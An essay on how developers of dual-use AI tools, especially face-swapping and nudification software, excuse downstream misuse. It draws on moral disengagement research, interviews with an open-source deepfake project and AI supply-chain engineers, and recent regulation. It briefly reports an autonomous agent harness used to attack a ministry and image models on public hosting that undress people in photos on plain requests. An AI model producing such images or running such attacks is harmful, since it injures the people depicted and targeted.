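# How developers of dual-use AI tools distance themselves from downstream harm

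## Dual-use tools and the psychology of excusing harm

A dual-use tool is a program or model that people can use for both legitimate and harmful purposes. Much useful software fits this description to some degree, and artificial intelligence (AI) has added many more cases. A model that writes convincing business letters can also write convincing fraud letters, and a program that finds security holes for a bank can find them for a thief. Developers seldom do the harm themselves. Someone else does it later, usually out of their sight, and many developers who hear about the harm decide that it has nothing to do with them. Psychologists have studied how people reach such conclusions, and philosophers have asked when those conclusions are correct.

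*The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) mentions a 2026 attack on Thailand's Ministry of Finance. The attacker used an open-source harness, a program that lets a language model plan and run a cyberattack by itself. The developer of a similar harness might open a news page and find the project's name there. This developer gave the code away so that small organisations could check their own networks, stated on the project's front page that it is for authorised testing only, has never met the attacker and earns nothing from the project. The developer would soon think that the instructions forbade this, that the attacker would have found another tool, and that a hammer breaks windows too. All of these replies may be true, but they are also convenient, so even the developer would find it hard to tell whether they are reasons or excuses.

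"Downstream" refers to everything that happens to a tool after its developer hands it on, publishes it or opens it to users. Downstream misuse occurs when someone else uses the tool to harm people, against or outside the developer's stated purposes. An accident, in which a well-meaning user gets a bad result, is not misuse. Harm that a customer does while using the product exactly as sold is not misuse either, although developers often make the same excuses for it.

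Export law shows how hard it is to separate good uses from bad ones in advance. In 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control agreement, added intrusion software to their list of controlled dual-use goods. Happe and colleagues recount that security researchers and large vendors objected that the rule hindered routine work such as sharing vulnerabilities across borders. The United States declined to implement the rule as written, and the members later narrowed it.

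### How people switch off self-reproach

In *Moral Disengagement in the Perpetration of Inhumanities*, the psychologist Albert Bandura (1999) examines how people with ordinary, decent standards can do harm and feel all right about it. He begins with how those standards normally restrain people. People watch what they are doing, judge it against their standards and circumstances, and expect to feel self-respect or self-condemnation afterwards. Expecting self-condemnation holds them back before they act.

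However, this process runs only when something activates it, and people have many ways of keeping it from starting without changing their moral standards. A programmer who thinks fraud is wrong goes on thinking so, but no longer sees their own work as contributing to it. Bandura calls this moral disengagement. It works through eight mechanisms, which affect how people see four things: the act itself, their own part in it, its consequences, and the people it hurts.

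| Mechanism | What the person does | Invented remark by a developer |
|---|---|---|
| Moral justification | Presents the act as service to a worthy purpose | "I published it to make everyone safer." |
| Euphemism | Gives the act a mild or technical name that hides who is affected and how | "Some users are exploring unfiltered outputs." |
| Advantageous comparison | Sets the act beside something worse | "Advertisers do far worse with your data every day." |
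| Displacement of responsibility | Treats an authority, a customer or a user as the one who answers for it | "The client's lawyers approved it, so it's on them." |
| Diffusion of responsibility | Feels little responsibility because many people each did a part | "I only wrote the file parser." |
| Disregard or distortion of consequences | Avoids, plays down or disputes the evidence of harm | "Nobody has ever shown me an actual victim." |
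| Dehumanisation | Stops seeing the victims as people with feelings | "To us they're just IDs." |
| Attribution of blame | Says that the victims, or circumstances, brought the harm about | "Anyone who still reuses passwords is asking for it." |

In this scheme, a developer who blames a user for misusing the tool is displacing responsibility. Attribution of blame means blaming the person who was harmed, or circumstances that supposedly left no choice.

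Bandura considers justification, euphemism and comparison, taken together, the most powerful set of mechanisms. The others only remove self-reproach, but these can also let a person take pride in a harmful act by giving it a high purpose. This seems relevant to developers, many of whom do have good purposes. It also means that pride in a project is poor evidence of whether it causes harm.

The experiments behind the theory mostly concern direct cruelty. In a 1975 study that Bandura describes, participants acted as supervisors and chose how strong an electric shock to give people who did badly at solving problems. Nobody received the shocks, but the supervisors did not know this. They punished more harshly when they decided as a group than when they decided alone, more harshly when they had heard the recipients described in animal terms, and more harshly still when both conditions applied.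 Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments suggest that distance matters, because fewer people obeyed an order to hurt someone as the victim's pain became easier to see and hear. Other work that Bandura cites found that even a strong sense of personal responsibility restrains people only weakly when they do not see the harm.

Operating a shock generator is very different from publishing code, so these results can't be taken as measurements of software developers. The finding about distance is probably the one that applies best to them. A developer sees download counts, bug reports and thank-you notes, but rarely hears from the victims of a misused tool, who have no reason to know who wrote it.

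Disengagement also tends to grow gradually. Bandura describes an American prison guard whose job at executions was to strap the condemned person's legs to the chair, which the guard did 126 times. At first the guard thought about the executions at home afterwards, but the thoughts went away, and in the end "it was just another job". The guard also pointed out that someone else was the executioner.

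### What the scales measure

Psychologists measure the tendency to excuse harm by asking people how far they agree with excuses for it. In *Mechanisms of Moral Disengagement in the Exercise of Moral Agency*, Bandura, Barbaranelli and colleagues (1996) gave 32 such statements, four for each mechanism of moral disengagement, to 799 schoolchildren aged 10 to 15 near Rome. The children rated each statement on a three-point scale from agreement to disagreement. Those who accepted more of the excuses behaved more aggressively and broke more rules, according to reports from the children themselves and from their parents, teachers and classmates.

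A statistical analysis of the answers found one general tendency, which accounted for 16.2% of the variation, and no distinct groups of items corresponding to the eight mechanisms. Bandura and colleagues therefore combined all the answers into a single score. It roughly measures how ready a child is to accept excuses in general, but not which excuse the child relies on, and it does not capture most of the variation in the answers.

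Some items in a student version of the *Mechanisms of Moral Disengagement Scale* describe situations close to a toolmaker's. Respondents judge whether a student who only suggests breaking the rules should escape blame if others then break them, and whether a person should escape blame for playing a small part in a harm that a group causes.

Moore, Detert and colleagues (2012), in *Why Employees Do Bad Things*, developed a shorter measure of moral disengagement for adults at work and tested it across five studies. Scores predicted self-reported misconduct, a decision to commit fraud, a self-serving decision at work, and unethical behaviour reported by supervisors and coworkers, even after the researchers controlled for other traits known to be relevant. Moore and colleagues treat the tendency to disengage as a stable trait, so a high score suggests that someone is prone to it but cannot establish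 that they disengaged over a particular release.

A deeper objection is that agreeing with an "excuse" may be a sincere moral judgement. Dahl and Waltzer (2018), in *Moral disengagement as psychological construct*, discuss the moral disengagement scale item "It is alright to fight to protect your friends". Someone who agrees may have turned off a principle against violence, or may hold two conflicting principles and put their friends first. The scale counts both people as disengaged. In their view, most of us sometimes break one principle for the sake of another and often feel torn about it, which would be odd if we had turned the first one off. A developer who believes that defenders need good attack tools may have weighed the matter carefully, and may even be right.

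Dahl and Waltzer seem to be right about individual answers, but it is less clear that they are right about overall scores. If high scorers were mainly people who weigh their principles carefully, it would be strange for them to commit more fraud and get worse reports from their coworkers. The scales probably measure a mix of disengagement, in Bandura's sense, and honest judgement, and nobody can tell from a questionnaire how much of each there is.

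Dahl and Waltzer make a second point that applies to almost everything known about developers. Bandura quotes tobacco executives and gun-rights advocates who defend themselves in public without a sign of regret, but people who are under attack or facing a lawsuit have good reasons to keep their doubts to themselves. The same goes for company press statements, maintainers' replies in angry threads, and, to a lesser extent, research interviews. Outsiders can't tell from such material whether a developer who dismisses a criticism is privately troubled by it, but they can examine whether the excuse is true and whether it answers the charge.

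### Many hands

Organisations, as well as individual psychology, can distance people from harm. The political theorist Dennis Thompson gave this problem its usual name, "the problem of many hands". In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, Thompson (1980) observes that so many officials contribute to a government decision, in so many ways, that it is difficult to hold any one of them responsible. People usually respond by blaming whoever is at the top, or by blaming everybody. Thompson thinks both responses distort what responsibility means. He would rather ask whether each official helped to cause the outcome and whether they acted knowingly and freely. Officials' excuses dispute one of these two points, and some do remove or reduce responsibility.

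In 1996, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem of many hands to computing, listing it as one of four barriers to accountability. The others were treating bugs as inevitable, blaming the computer, and letting software owners keep the rights to a product without being liable for what it does. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) applies her argument to machine learning.

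The problem of many hands differs from Bandura's diffusion of responsibility, which is a feeling, although the two often occur together. Many hands is a real difficulty in working out who did what, and it remains even when everyone involved is honest and troubled. Bandura found that a dealer who sold weapons to dictators was surrounded by manufacturers, warehouse operators, shippers and people who obtained export licences. Most of them ran legitimate businesses, and each saw only a decent trade. An AI agent for breaking into computers also involves a chain of people and companies. Happe and colleagues list users, model providers, the developers of the surrounding program, those who deploy it and those who maintain it.

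Braham and van Hees distinguish a responsibility void, in which no individual is responsible for an outcome, from fragmented responsibility, in which different people are responsible for different features of it. Misuse of a tool rarely creates a void, because the person who misused it is usually responsible for at least part of the harm. The open question is whether the developer is also responsible for part of it, and for how much.

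Luciano Floridi, a philosopher of information, has given the most demanding answer, in work from 2013 and 2016 on what he calls distributed moral responsibility. He is concerned with harms that arise from many small actions, each innocent or nearly so. Because no one may be guilty in such cases, he separates responsibility from guilt. He holds everyone in the network whose action helped cause the harm fully responsible by default, whatever they intended, but individuals may then show why they should be excused. The legal model is strict liability, under which a firm pays for damage without anyone having to prove negligence. The purpose is to give everyone in the network a reason to take care.

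Floridi's default of full responsibility would be unworkable if applied to software without limits. Almost any cyberattack depends on an operating system, a compiler and hundreds of small libraries, and the people who wrote them cannot all be fully responsible for it. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) describes two errors: overloading some people with responsibility and letting others evade it. Floridi's view can avoid the first error because the default is open to challenge, but the outcome then depends heavily on what counts as a good reason to excuse someone.

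### When an excuse is sound

These discussions suggest a workable test. A developer's share of responsibility for misuse depends on how much they contributed to the harm, how far they could foresee it, and how much they could reasonably have done to reduce it. Each factor is a matter of degree, and there is no formula for combining them. An advantage of the test is that people can apply it without knowing what the developer feels.

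For Porter and colleagues, being one cause among several is enough to count as contributing to a harm. They suggest a test from legal theory, under which a cause is a necessary element of a set of conditions that are together sufficient for the result. If a harness, a language model and a badly protected server were together enough for a break-in, and the model and server would not have been enough without the harness, then the harness was a cause, even if the attacker could have downloaded a different one. The inevitability claim, that the harm would have happened anyway, therefore does not rule out a contribution, though it may show that withholding the tool would have achieved little. The size of the contribution still matters, and the developers of a spreadsheet program contributed very little to the success of a fraud ring that keeps its accounts in it.

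Foreseeable harm includes any harm a reasonable developer would have noticed by looking, even if the actual developer did not notice it. Deliberate ignorance is therefore no defence. In Bandura's account, an arms dealer said of how the weapons were used, "I don't ever want to know that." What a developer can foresee also changes with time. A developer may have been unable to predict the first abuse of a tool, but that excuse is much weaker after a credible report arrives. The danger can also grow without any change to the tool itself, as when someone runs an old agent with a stronger model.

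Most of the disagreement is about power, because of the words "at acceptable cost". Porter and colleagues offer some help in their criteria for assigning duties. A duty should be achievable given the person's abilities and support, require effort in proportion to the need, and not conflict with the person's other duties. Running an abuse desk is achievable for a large company but not for a volunteer with two free evenings a week. The cost also includes what legitimate users lose when a developer restricts or withdraws a tool.

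An excuse can be true and still fail to answer the charge. Bandura quotes a gun industry executive: "you can't design a product and insure who is going to get it". That is true, and it gives the tool-neutrality claim, that only the user of a tool can do wrong with it, much of its appeal. But a lawsuit of the time accused manufacturers of oversupplying shops in states with lax laws while knowing that people resold the guns to juveniles and criminals elsewhere. If that was so, the manufacturers could have reduced the harm by shipping fewer guns to those shops, even though they couldn't guarantee who would get the guns.

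"I can't control what people do with it" can be a sound defence from one developer and an evasion from another. It is true for someone who published a general image-processing library ten years ago. It is false for a firm that offers voice cloning as a hosted model and has a folder of unread complaints, because the model runs on the firm's own servers, where staff can see requests and close accounts. A developer who released an open-weight model last week is telling the truth about today, since anyone can now download the model's trained parameters and run them beyond the developer's reach. But the developer had control until the release and chose to give it up. Any judgement of the developer should therefore focus on the decision to release, including what the developer could have known by then and what would have been lost by withholding or delaying the model.

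## An open-source face-swapping project

Open-source developers publish their code for anyone to take and often never learn who took it. Widder, Nafus and colleagues (2022), in *Limits and Possibilities for “Ethical AI” in Open Source*, asked members of one open-source project how they thought about misuse. The project develops a program for making deepfakes, videos in which software replaces one person's face with another's. Its leaders say they oppose pornographic deepfakes of people who have not consented. According to a 2019 count that Widder and colleagues cite, such pornography made up 96% of the deepfakes online.

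### The project and its members

An anonymous user posted the first widely available face-swapping algorithm in a Reddit forum that Reddit later banned. The project's first leader copied the algorithm to GitHub, a site where programmers share code and work on it together. Later leaders rewrote the program. No company backs the project, although it accepts donations. More than 500 users are often online at once across its chat server and message board.

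Widder and colleagues chose the project because it was an extreme case, in which ethical reasoning should be easy to observe, and because its leaders were unusually willing to discuss ethics. Its members had probably thought about misuse more than most developers have, so the project is a good source of arguments but doesn't give a reliable estimate of how common they are.

David Gray Widder, then a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University, asked the project's leaders for permission and wrote an invitation with them, which one leader posted in the chat server. Eleven people completed interviews. All were men, mostly from the United States and Europe, and the most common age group was 35 to 44. They had a median of seven years' programming experience and two years with the project. Some wrote or tested code, some helped users or moderated discussions, and others used the program as a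 hobby or for work. Most interviews were video calls of about an hour, and two were text chats.

Widder and colleagues warn that interviews may be a poor guide to how people behave, and that open-source communities differ too much for the findings to apply to all of them. Recruiting through the project's leaders probably narrowed the sample, since someone using the program to make pornography of a neighbour would have had good reason to ignore their invitation. Still, the participants spoke confidentially and were not defending a lawsuit, and some said things that reflected badly on the project.

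### Freedom 0 and the licence

Many participants began with the licence. The free-software movement's Freedom 0 holds that anyone may run a program for any purpose. In Stack Overflow's *Can you stop your open-source project from being used for evil?* (2022), Widder explains that Richard Stallman founded the Free Software Foundation after proprietary software kept him from repairing a broken printer. The movement therefore grew out of resistance to makers who control what users can do, and someone who shares that history may see a developer who polices users as another such maker.

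The project uses the GNU General Public License (GPL), which puts Freedom 0 into legal terms and requires anyone who distributes a modified version to pass on the same freedoms. One leader said of misuse, "we can't do anything about that". Another participant said of the licence, "there is no takesies-backsies". A moderator thought that giving up open source would "kill the project", partly because volunteers would stop contributing.

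The leaders were largely right that they could no longer change the licence, because they would need the consent of many past contributors, some of them anonymous. However, Widder and colleagues point out that the leader who regretted having so little control had helped choose the licence, and did not mention that there had been a choice. Other licences restrict harmful uses, and a movement called Ethical Source promotes them.

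The GPL also restricts developers less than some participants thought. It stops them from adding legal conditions on use, but it does not require them to answer an abuser's questions or make abuse convenient. They can build a filter into their own version, as long as others remain free to remove it.

The leaders had discussed a filter that would recognise and block pornographic images, and a watermark that would identify the videos as deepfakes. Some participants saw no point, since anyone could edit the code and "just rip it out again". Others objected that forcing restrictions on people would "actively invade our user systems". One leader worried that if the project added a filter, someone would publish a copy without it and users would move to the copy, where nobody enforced any rules. The filter would then weaken the community's influence over its own users. This prediction may be correct,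 but the project had not tested it.

### The paint manufacturer

Several participants said the program was only a tool. One compared the project to a company that makes paint and canvas, which nobody blames for an offensive picture, and then to Photoshop. Another admitted that face swapping "has a greater potential to harm people" than Photoshop, but thought its use should be left to "the individual conscience of the user". People defending Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, later compared it to a pen.

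The claim that tools are neutral usually rests on the idea that a tool has no moral character, which philosophers have mostly focused on. Langdon Winner's 1980 essay *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* described overpasses on Long Island that the planner Robert Moses supposedly had built too low for buses, to keep poor and Black New Yorkers away from the beaches. Historians have since disputed the story. Winner's example of the mechanical tomato harvester is more useful here because it doesn't depend on anyone having bad intentions. The machine was expensive and suited large farms, and the number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973. Widder and colleagues cite Bruno Latour's related argument that an object's design contains a "script" that encourages some uses and makes others harder.

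Joseph Pitt defends the neutrality of technology in his 2014 essay *"Guns Don't Kill, People Kill"*. He argues that values belong to people and can't be found in objects. Anyone who inspects a low bridge will find a structure of a certain height. If Robert Moses wanted to exclude the poor, that wish was in his head, and the bridge would be the same if he had only wanted to save money on concrete.

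Pitt may well be right that objects are neutral, but this does not help the developers much. If the values were in Moses rather than the bridge, Moses is still open to blame. A philosopher who locates all values in people has to consider the people who designed a tool as well as those who use it.

One participant thought the developers' decisions influence how often people misuse the program. The participant said that people who want to make abusive pornography are not very interested in how the program works and "just want the end result", so the manual set-up already put some of them off. A built-in restriction "would stop a lot of people already", the participant said, although very good programmers would be able to remove it. People can accept this argument that design matters whatever they think about the moral character of software.

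The paint comparison is also misleading because a painter supplies nearly all the skill that goes into an offensive picture, and such pictures are a tiny share of what people paint. A face-swapping program does the difficult part itself, fitting a new face convincingly onto a moving one, and its developers know that most deepfakes online are pornographic. Face swapping does have legitimate uses. Vice reported that the satirical series *Sassy Justice* and an advertisement for the Belgian football association both had links to DeepFaceLab, another open-source face-swapping program. The paint comparison therefore suits a general image-processing library fairly well, a face swapper less well, and an app that only removes clothes from photographs not at all.

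Leaving the matter to users has a practical drawback too, because they may be unknown. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) reports that both the developer and the deployer of the system were unknown in 9.4% of the cases in a database of AI incidents. Deepfakes made up 80% of those cases, and most of the deepfakes appeared anonymously on social media.

### The genie and the rival tools

Participants also made the inevitability claim. "This genie's out of the bottle," said one who opposed banning the technology. Others listed competing programs that people would use if the project shut down. One leader thought someone had probably used the program to try to influence an election, but said that person would otherwise have used another app. This leader had joined believing that such things would happen "whether or not I participated".

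Suppose 600 people use this program to make pornography of someone without that person's consent. If the program did not exist, 400 of them would succeed with a rival program and the other 200 would give up. The program therefore adds 200 cases. A critic who blames it for all 600 overstates its effect, but the developer is also wrong to say that it makes no difference.

Now suppose that the developers add a filter that one user in ten can remove. The 400 people who could use a rival program still succeed. Of the 200 who depend on this program, 20 remove the filter and 180 fail. Even though skilled users can remove it, the filter prevents 180 of the 200 cases that withdrawing the program would prevent, and artists and satirists can still use the program for anything the filter doesn't block.

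| Situation (all numbers invented) | People who succeed | Cases prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Program available without a filter | 600 | 0 |
| Program does not exist | 400 | 200 |
| Filter that one user in ten can remove | 420 | 180 |
| Same filter, but half of the 180 find an unfiltered copy | 510 | 90 |

The last row is the participants' best reply. Removing a filter takes skill, but downloading a copy with the filter already removed may take none. If all 180 found such a copy, the filter would achieve nothing, and it could do harm if the copy also drew people away from a community with rules. In the example, all abusers also count equally, although the few who can remove a filter might make most of the images. Neither the participants nor their critics had real numbers for any of this.

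The inevitability claim holds when a rival is equally good, equally easy to find and use, and already available. Then 600 people succeed with or without the program. This may have been close to the truth for some participants, who could name several competing programs. One of them thought a competitor was as good as anything the leading visual-effects companies had. The claim is also more plausible for a minor contributor, whose work someone else would do, than for a leader who decides what the program will become. It is least plausible for whoever publishes a capability first.

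If two programs are equally good, and everyone who succeeds with one would otherwise succeed with the other, each developer can truthfully say that shutting down alone would prevent nothing. Yet if both shut down, they would prevent all 600 cases. Widder and colleagues observe that stopping the technology altogether would take agreement among many uncoordinated developers, companies and states. This is a good reason for a single volunteer not to feel obliged to quit, and also a reason to want rules that apply to all the programs at once. Some participants opposed such rules as well, arguing that a ban would only drive the work underground.

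### Wide access as a good in itself

Some participants were proud of the program. One said that machine learning was usually limited to academics and that the aim was to make it "as accessible as possible for people". Another was thrilled that "the everyman" could get near-professional results. Widder and colleagues note that the tools for this "everyman" are made and used largely by men, while the pornography overwhelmingly shows women.

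This pride is hard to reconcile with the inevitability claim. If the program lets many people make face swaps who otherwise could not, some of them will probably be abusers, so the program does make a difference. If abusers could do just as well with rival programs, so could artists. A developer could reconcile the two claims by showing that abusers are more skilled or more determined than artists, so that only artists need an easy program. But the participant who said that abusers "just want the end result" believed nearly the opposite.

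One of the leaders made a related argument that more deepfakes would provide "inoculation", because satire and other harmless fakes teach viewers not to trust everything they see. This might work against false news, although another participant found it frightening that people might no longer be able to trust video evidence. It does much less for victims of pornographic deepfakes, because a woman whose colleagues pass around such a video suffers even if they all know it is fake. Widder and colleagues cite research in which victims report anxiety, illness and job loss.

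Other participants took comfort from how hard it was to make a convincing fake. One minor contributor guessed that the developers kept the program difficult on purpose, to keep out people with bad intentions. But the leaders were working to make the results better and more realistic, so any protection this difficulty gave was temporary.

### Refusing to help

The project did act against misuse. Its GitHub page has a prominent statement that the program is for ethical uses and that the leaders refuse to support non-consensual, illegal or otherwise questionable uses. Even discussing sexual content in the chat server risks an immediate ban. The leaders told Widder they had banned people for requesting help with forbidden deepfakes, often after discussing the case privately.

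One leader did not object to pornography itself, but supported refusing to help with any of it because consent was impossible to check. The person in the video might be the user's wife or a neighbour's 12-year-old daughter.

Volunteers can refuse to support some users without violating Freedom 0, because those users can still run the program for any purpose. One participant saw no reason to spend time helping a stranger put a film star's face on a pornographic actor. Newcomers also learn from the rule what the community finds acceptable, which may matter more than the few bans. Users who spoke to Widder thought the developers were "probably doing all they can".

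How much abuse the rule prevented is unknown. A leader admitted that people who use the program for abuse "are not going to tell us". Refusing help must work best while a program is hard to use, but the leaders were trying to make theirs easier to use. Abusers can also get advice elsewhere. University of Florida's *Tracing the online networks behind AI-generated nude images* (2026) describes work by Kevin Butler and colleagues on internet forums that spread the knowledge and resources behind such images.

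The leaders adopted some of these measures in response to outside pressure. After news stories linked the project to non-consensual pornography, Google removed it from search results, GitHub put its code behind a login page, and Discord, which runs the chat service, banned some members. One leader said the public statements were a response to Google's delisting and GitHub's block. This leader also worked with GitHub to remove pornographic images from old discussion threads, and adopted a code of conduct as a condition for removing the login page.

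Several participants cared sincerely about consent, so it would be unfair to attribute everything to pressure. But one leader did not expect to feel "particularly bad" about uses they disagreed with, and would instead be bothered if a harmful video went viral with the project's name on it, because of the "association with my product". People who believed they could do nothing about misuse took several measures once the project's visibility was at stake. The leaders also complained, with some justification, that a rival project linked directly to a pornographic website and had apparently faced no such restrictions.

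The rule did not extend to the crash reports that the program could produce to help developers find faults. One leader sometimes learned from these reports that people were using the program for pornography, but tried not to read those details, saying "they're not important for what I'm doing." The leader accepted that someone could argue for banning such users on sight, but wanted to use the reports to improve the software.

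This is close to what Bandura calls disregard of consequences, with a good purpose to justify it. The leader's defence is partly reasonable, because the leader could not stop those people from running the program and fixing a fault helps every user. But the project's main measure against pornography was to refuse technical support for it, and fixing a fault that someone hit while making pornography amounts to technical support. The reports were also among the few signs of actual misuse that reached the project. The leader could at least have counted them and shown the others how common such uses were before they decided against a filter.

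### From face swaps to undressing apps

Events outside the project provide some evidence on whether released software can be withdrawn. In 2019 the creator of DeepNude, an app that made fake nude images of women from ordinary photographs, withdrew it after a public backlash. Other people had already published copies of the code, and GitHub removed them, according to a Motherboard report quoted in Slashdot's *GitHub Removed Open Source Versions of 'Deepfakes' Porn App DeepNude*. Daily Dot's *GitHub bans DeepNude apps* also used the genie metaphor and reported that the apps kept spreading elsewhere.

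In April 2024 GitHub proposed a broader rule in *A policy proposal on our approach to deepfake tools and responsible AI*. The company would remove projects designed for making non-consensual intimate images but continue to host dual-use ones, as it already did with security research. In the public discussion, GitHub's *Add Policy on Synthetic and Manipulated Media Tools*, commenters repeated much of what Widder had heard. One asked whether kitchen knives should be banned too, and said anyone who wanted a deepfake would find a tool somewhere else. Earlier in the discussion, a GitHub employee had explained that the rule would reduce the supply of tools "configured for harm to a mass audience". This is the right way to answer the inevitability claim, because the rule aims to reduce the number of abusers rather than eliminate them.

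The developer of DeepFaceLab joined the discussion after GitHub objected to the project's links to mrdeepfakes.com, a site for pornographic deepfakes. The developer said that the links led only to the site's forum, and that rules like this would make researchers "go underground", leaving nobody with material for training deepfake detectors. The developer also threatened to keep a new face-swapping method from the public and give it only to "VIP customers". The point about detectors deserves an answer, and GitHub said it wanted the research to stay public. But the threat makes it harder to argue that developers have no control, because this developer was proposing to control who could use the new method. The National Center on Sexual Exploitation, a campaign group, says in *VICTORY! Microsoft’s GitHub Takes Concrete Steps to Combat Image-Based Sexual Abuse* that GitHub later removed several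 repositories, including DeepFaceLab.

The face-swapping community had set its own norm of refusing support. By May 2026, GitHub's moderators were judging a project partly by its documentation, the sites it links to and "the nature of support provided by the project maintainers", according to GitHub's *Synthetic media and AI tools*, so the help maintainers give could count against their project.

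Users continued to get around bans. In 2025 they re-uploaded more than 5,000 models for imitating real people to the hosting site Hugging Face after another site, Civitai, had banned the models, as 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports. This only partly supports the argument about rival tools, because it shows that the models survived but not how many of their former users followed them. Mrdeepfakes.com closed the same year, with no plan to relaunch. According to its closing notice, quoted in 404 Media's *Mr. Deepfakes, the Biggest Deepfake Porn Site on the Internet*, it closed because a service provider had cut it off.

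Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* reports that the main site of Clothoff, a service for making fake nudes, received 1.98 million visits in October 2025, more than twice its monthly average from December 2024 to May 2025. Free code for making such images had been circulating for years by then, but the site needs only a photograph. If the code were a full substitute, the site would have had far fewer visitors. This fits the participant's view that many abusers will not do much work, and suggests that modest obstacles can deter some of them.

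In the interviews, one participant contrasted open-source programs with apps that run on a server, where the operator can filter images. That distinction is now a weaker excuse, because much open-source AI also runs on servers. Hugging Face offers "Spaces", demonstrations that let anyone run a model in a web browser. Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026), in *Unmoderated by Design*, used a language model to review the code of the most popular Spaces that produce images or video. Only 3% checked their output, and none checked what users asked for. Given a plain request, seven of nine leading image-editing models undressed the person in an AI-generated test photograph. Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT refuse such requests, according to Stan (2026), in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*.

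Bouchaud and Semenzin also set up image-editing Spaces that returned only an error message, and recorded what people asked for. In one week they collected 1,081 different requests, of which 73% were sexual. Among the sexual requests, 83% sought to undress or otherwise sexualise a person in the uploaded picture, and 6.7% targeted a minor. A language model classified the requests and the researchers checked a sample, but nobody knows how many of the pictures showed real people. The Spaces had no sexual branding, yet about six in ten of all requests were to sexualise someone in a picture. Given these results, a developer who releases a general image editor without a filter can hardly call such requests unforeseeable.

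Some developers cannot even use the excuse that their tool is general-purpose. *A hidden network of nudifying tools was found lurking* (Priyadarshini, 2026) describes an investigation that found explicit image generators inside hundreds of apps disguised as pet-photo editors, language tutors and the like. The developers evidently knew what the generators were for, since they hid them.

Lawmakers have moved from punishing users to regulating makers. In October 2026 Britain's Home Office published *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026), police guidance on new offences. Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026) reports that a European Union ban, in force since 2 December 2026, covers supplying or using AI systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover,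 whichever is higher. Providers need adequate technical safeguards before they put a system on the EU market, according to Kitson's *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (2026). Enforcement may be uneven at first. The week before the ban began, 81 members of the European Parliament raised concerns that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still had no proper framework for enforcing it, according to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026).

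## Engineers who build one part of a larger system

The members of the face-swapping project worked on a complete program and knew roughly what people did with it. Many AI engineers know much less, because they build one part of a product that another company finishes and sells. For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 AI engineers about the harm their work might contribute to. The participants came from eight companies, three universities and six open-source projects, and all but one were men.

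Employers increasingly ask these engineers to fill in checklists and questionnaires about possible harms, as part of what companies call responsible AI. The engineers Widder and Nafus interviewed readily agreed that AI could do harm. But many did not think they had the authority, the ability or the duty to deal with it, and they nearly always thought the job belonged to someone outside their team. Widder and Nafus found participants through public email addresses, existing contacts, paid services and referrals, so the interviews are better evidence of how engineers reason than of how many reason this way.

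### From the laboratory to the power plant

Since the 1970s, programmers have divided large systems into modules. Each module hides its inner workings behind a simple interface, so other people can use it without understanding it. An engineer can also write a module, such as one that draws boxes around people in a picture, without knowing what others will use it for.

Widder and Nafus give the example of a system that detects people at the perimeter of a power plant. An academic might publish the method, and an open-source project might turn it into a free, ready-trained model. A systems integrator, a firm that assembles other people's components for a customer, might then train the model further to work with the plant's equipment. Each would typically see and control different things.

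| Person | What they can see | What they can change |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher who publishes the method | Test results on standard images | The method, the warnings in the paper, whether to release code |
| Maintainer of the open-source library | Download counts, bug reports, users' questions | The model, its documentation, which functions come ready-made |
| Systems integrator | The site, the cameras, what the customer asks for | What the system records, who gets the alerts, whether to take the job |
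| Managers at the plant | Who appears on camera and what happens to them | Where the cameras point, who watches, when to switch the system off |

Suppose the managers later turn some cameras inward and use the model to time workers' breaks. The researcher could hardly have foreseen this and can't stop it. The maintainer can't stop it either, but may have had a hint if someone asked how to measure how long a person stays in view. If the managers hire the firm to carry out the plan, the integrator will know about it and can refuse. All three can truthfully say they did not decide to watch the workers, but this excuses the researcher much more than the integrator.

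Even people far from the final product can sometimes make misuse harder. One participant's team removed parts of its tools that would have made it too easy to turn face detection, which finds faces in a picture, into facial recognition, which identifies whose they are. Anyone could still train a recognition model, but it would take more work.

Participants who worked furthest from a final product were especially likely to call technology neutral. One compared himself to someone who makes pipe-making equipment, which a customer then uses to make gun barrels. He did not know how he could stop the harm, "because I didn't make the gun". An academic who had developed a general method for optimising machine-learning models saw no potential for abuse beyond what any machine learning allows. Widder and Nafus object that such a method also makes harmful systems work better. They are right, but the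 academic's excuse still seems fairly sound, because his contribution to any particular harm is tiny and he could do little about it except stop publishing.

The engineer who built machine-translation demonstrations out of existing open-source components has a weaker case. He did not take full responsibility for the framework he had used, and thought that "the final responsibility lies at the client's side". If the translations were biased, he expected the next engineer to know about the problem. But he had chosen the components, and a demonstration is meant to persuade other people to build on it, so he could at least have told them what he had not checked.

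Participants generally believed that engineers gain control as a component gets closer to a particular use. But the technical lead at a company that made virtual-reality services for the defence industry was glad that program managers dealt with the users, which let him "turn a blind eye to certain social aspects". The company screened its customers and had met most of them in person, yet it was changing its procedures to keep him out of customer conversations, because "frankly, I shouldn't be" involved. His distance from customers came from how the company organised its work rather than from the technology.

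Companies also divide up the work of thinking about harm. One participant never thought about responsible AI during a normal week because nobody had given him time for it. A researcher who talked to customers said filling in ethics assessment forms was not his role, although he suspected he could do it better than the software engineers who did. Some teams passed the forms to contractors. At another company, executives cancelled two large contracts over ethical concerns, and an engineer on the team learned of it from an announcement. He agreed with the decision but wished he could have taken part.

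### Located accountability

Checklists often assume that whoever fills them in can see the whole system. Widder and Nafus think this is unrealistic, and draw instead on the anthropologist Lucy Suchman's idea of located accountability. *Located accountabilities in technology production* (Suchman, 2002) contrasts this idea with a "view from nowhere", in which designers overlook their own position and treat what they make as a self-contained device. For Suchman, developing a system means entering a network of working relationships, in which engineers answer for what they can see and do from their own place. This includes how they deal with the people they depend on and the people who depend on them.

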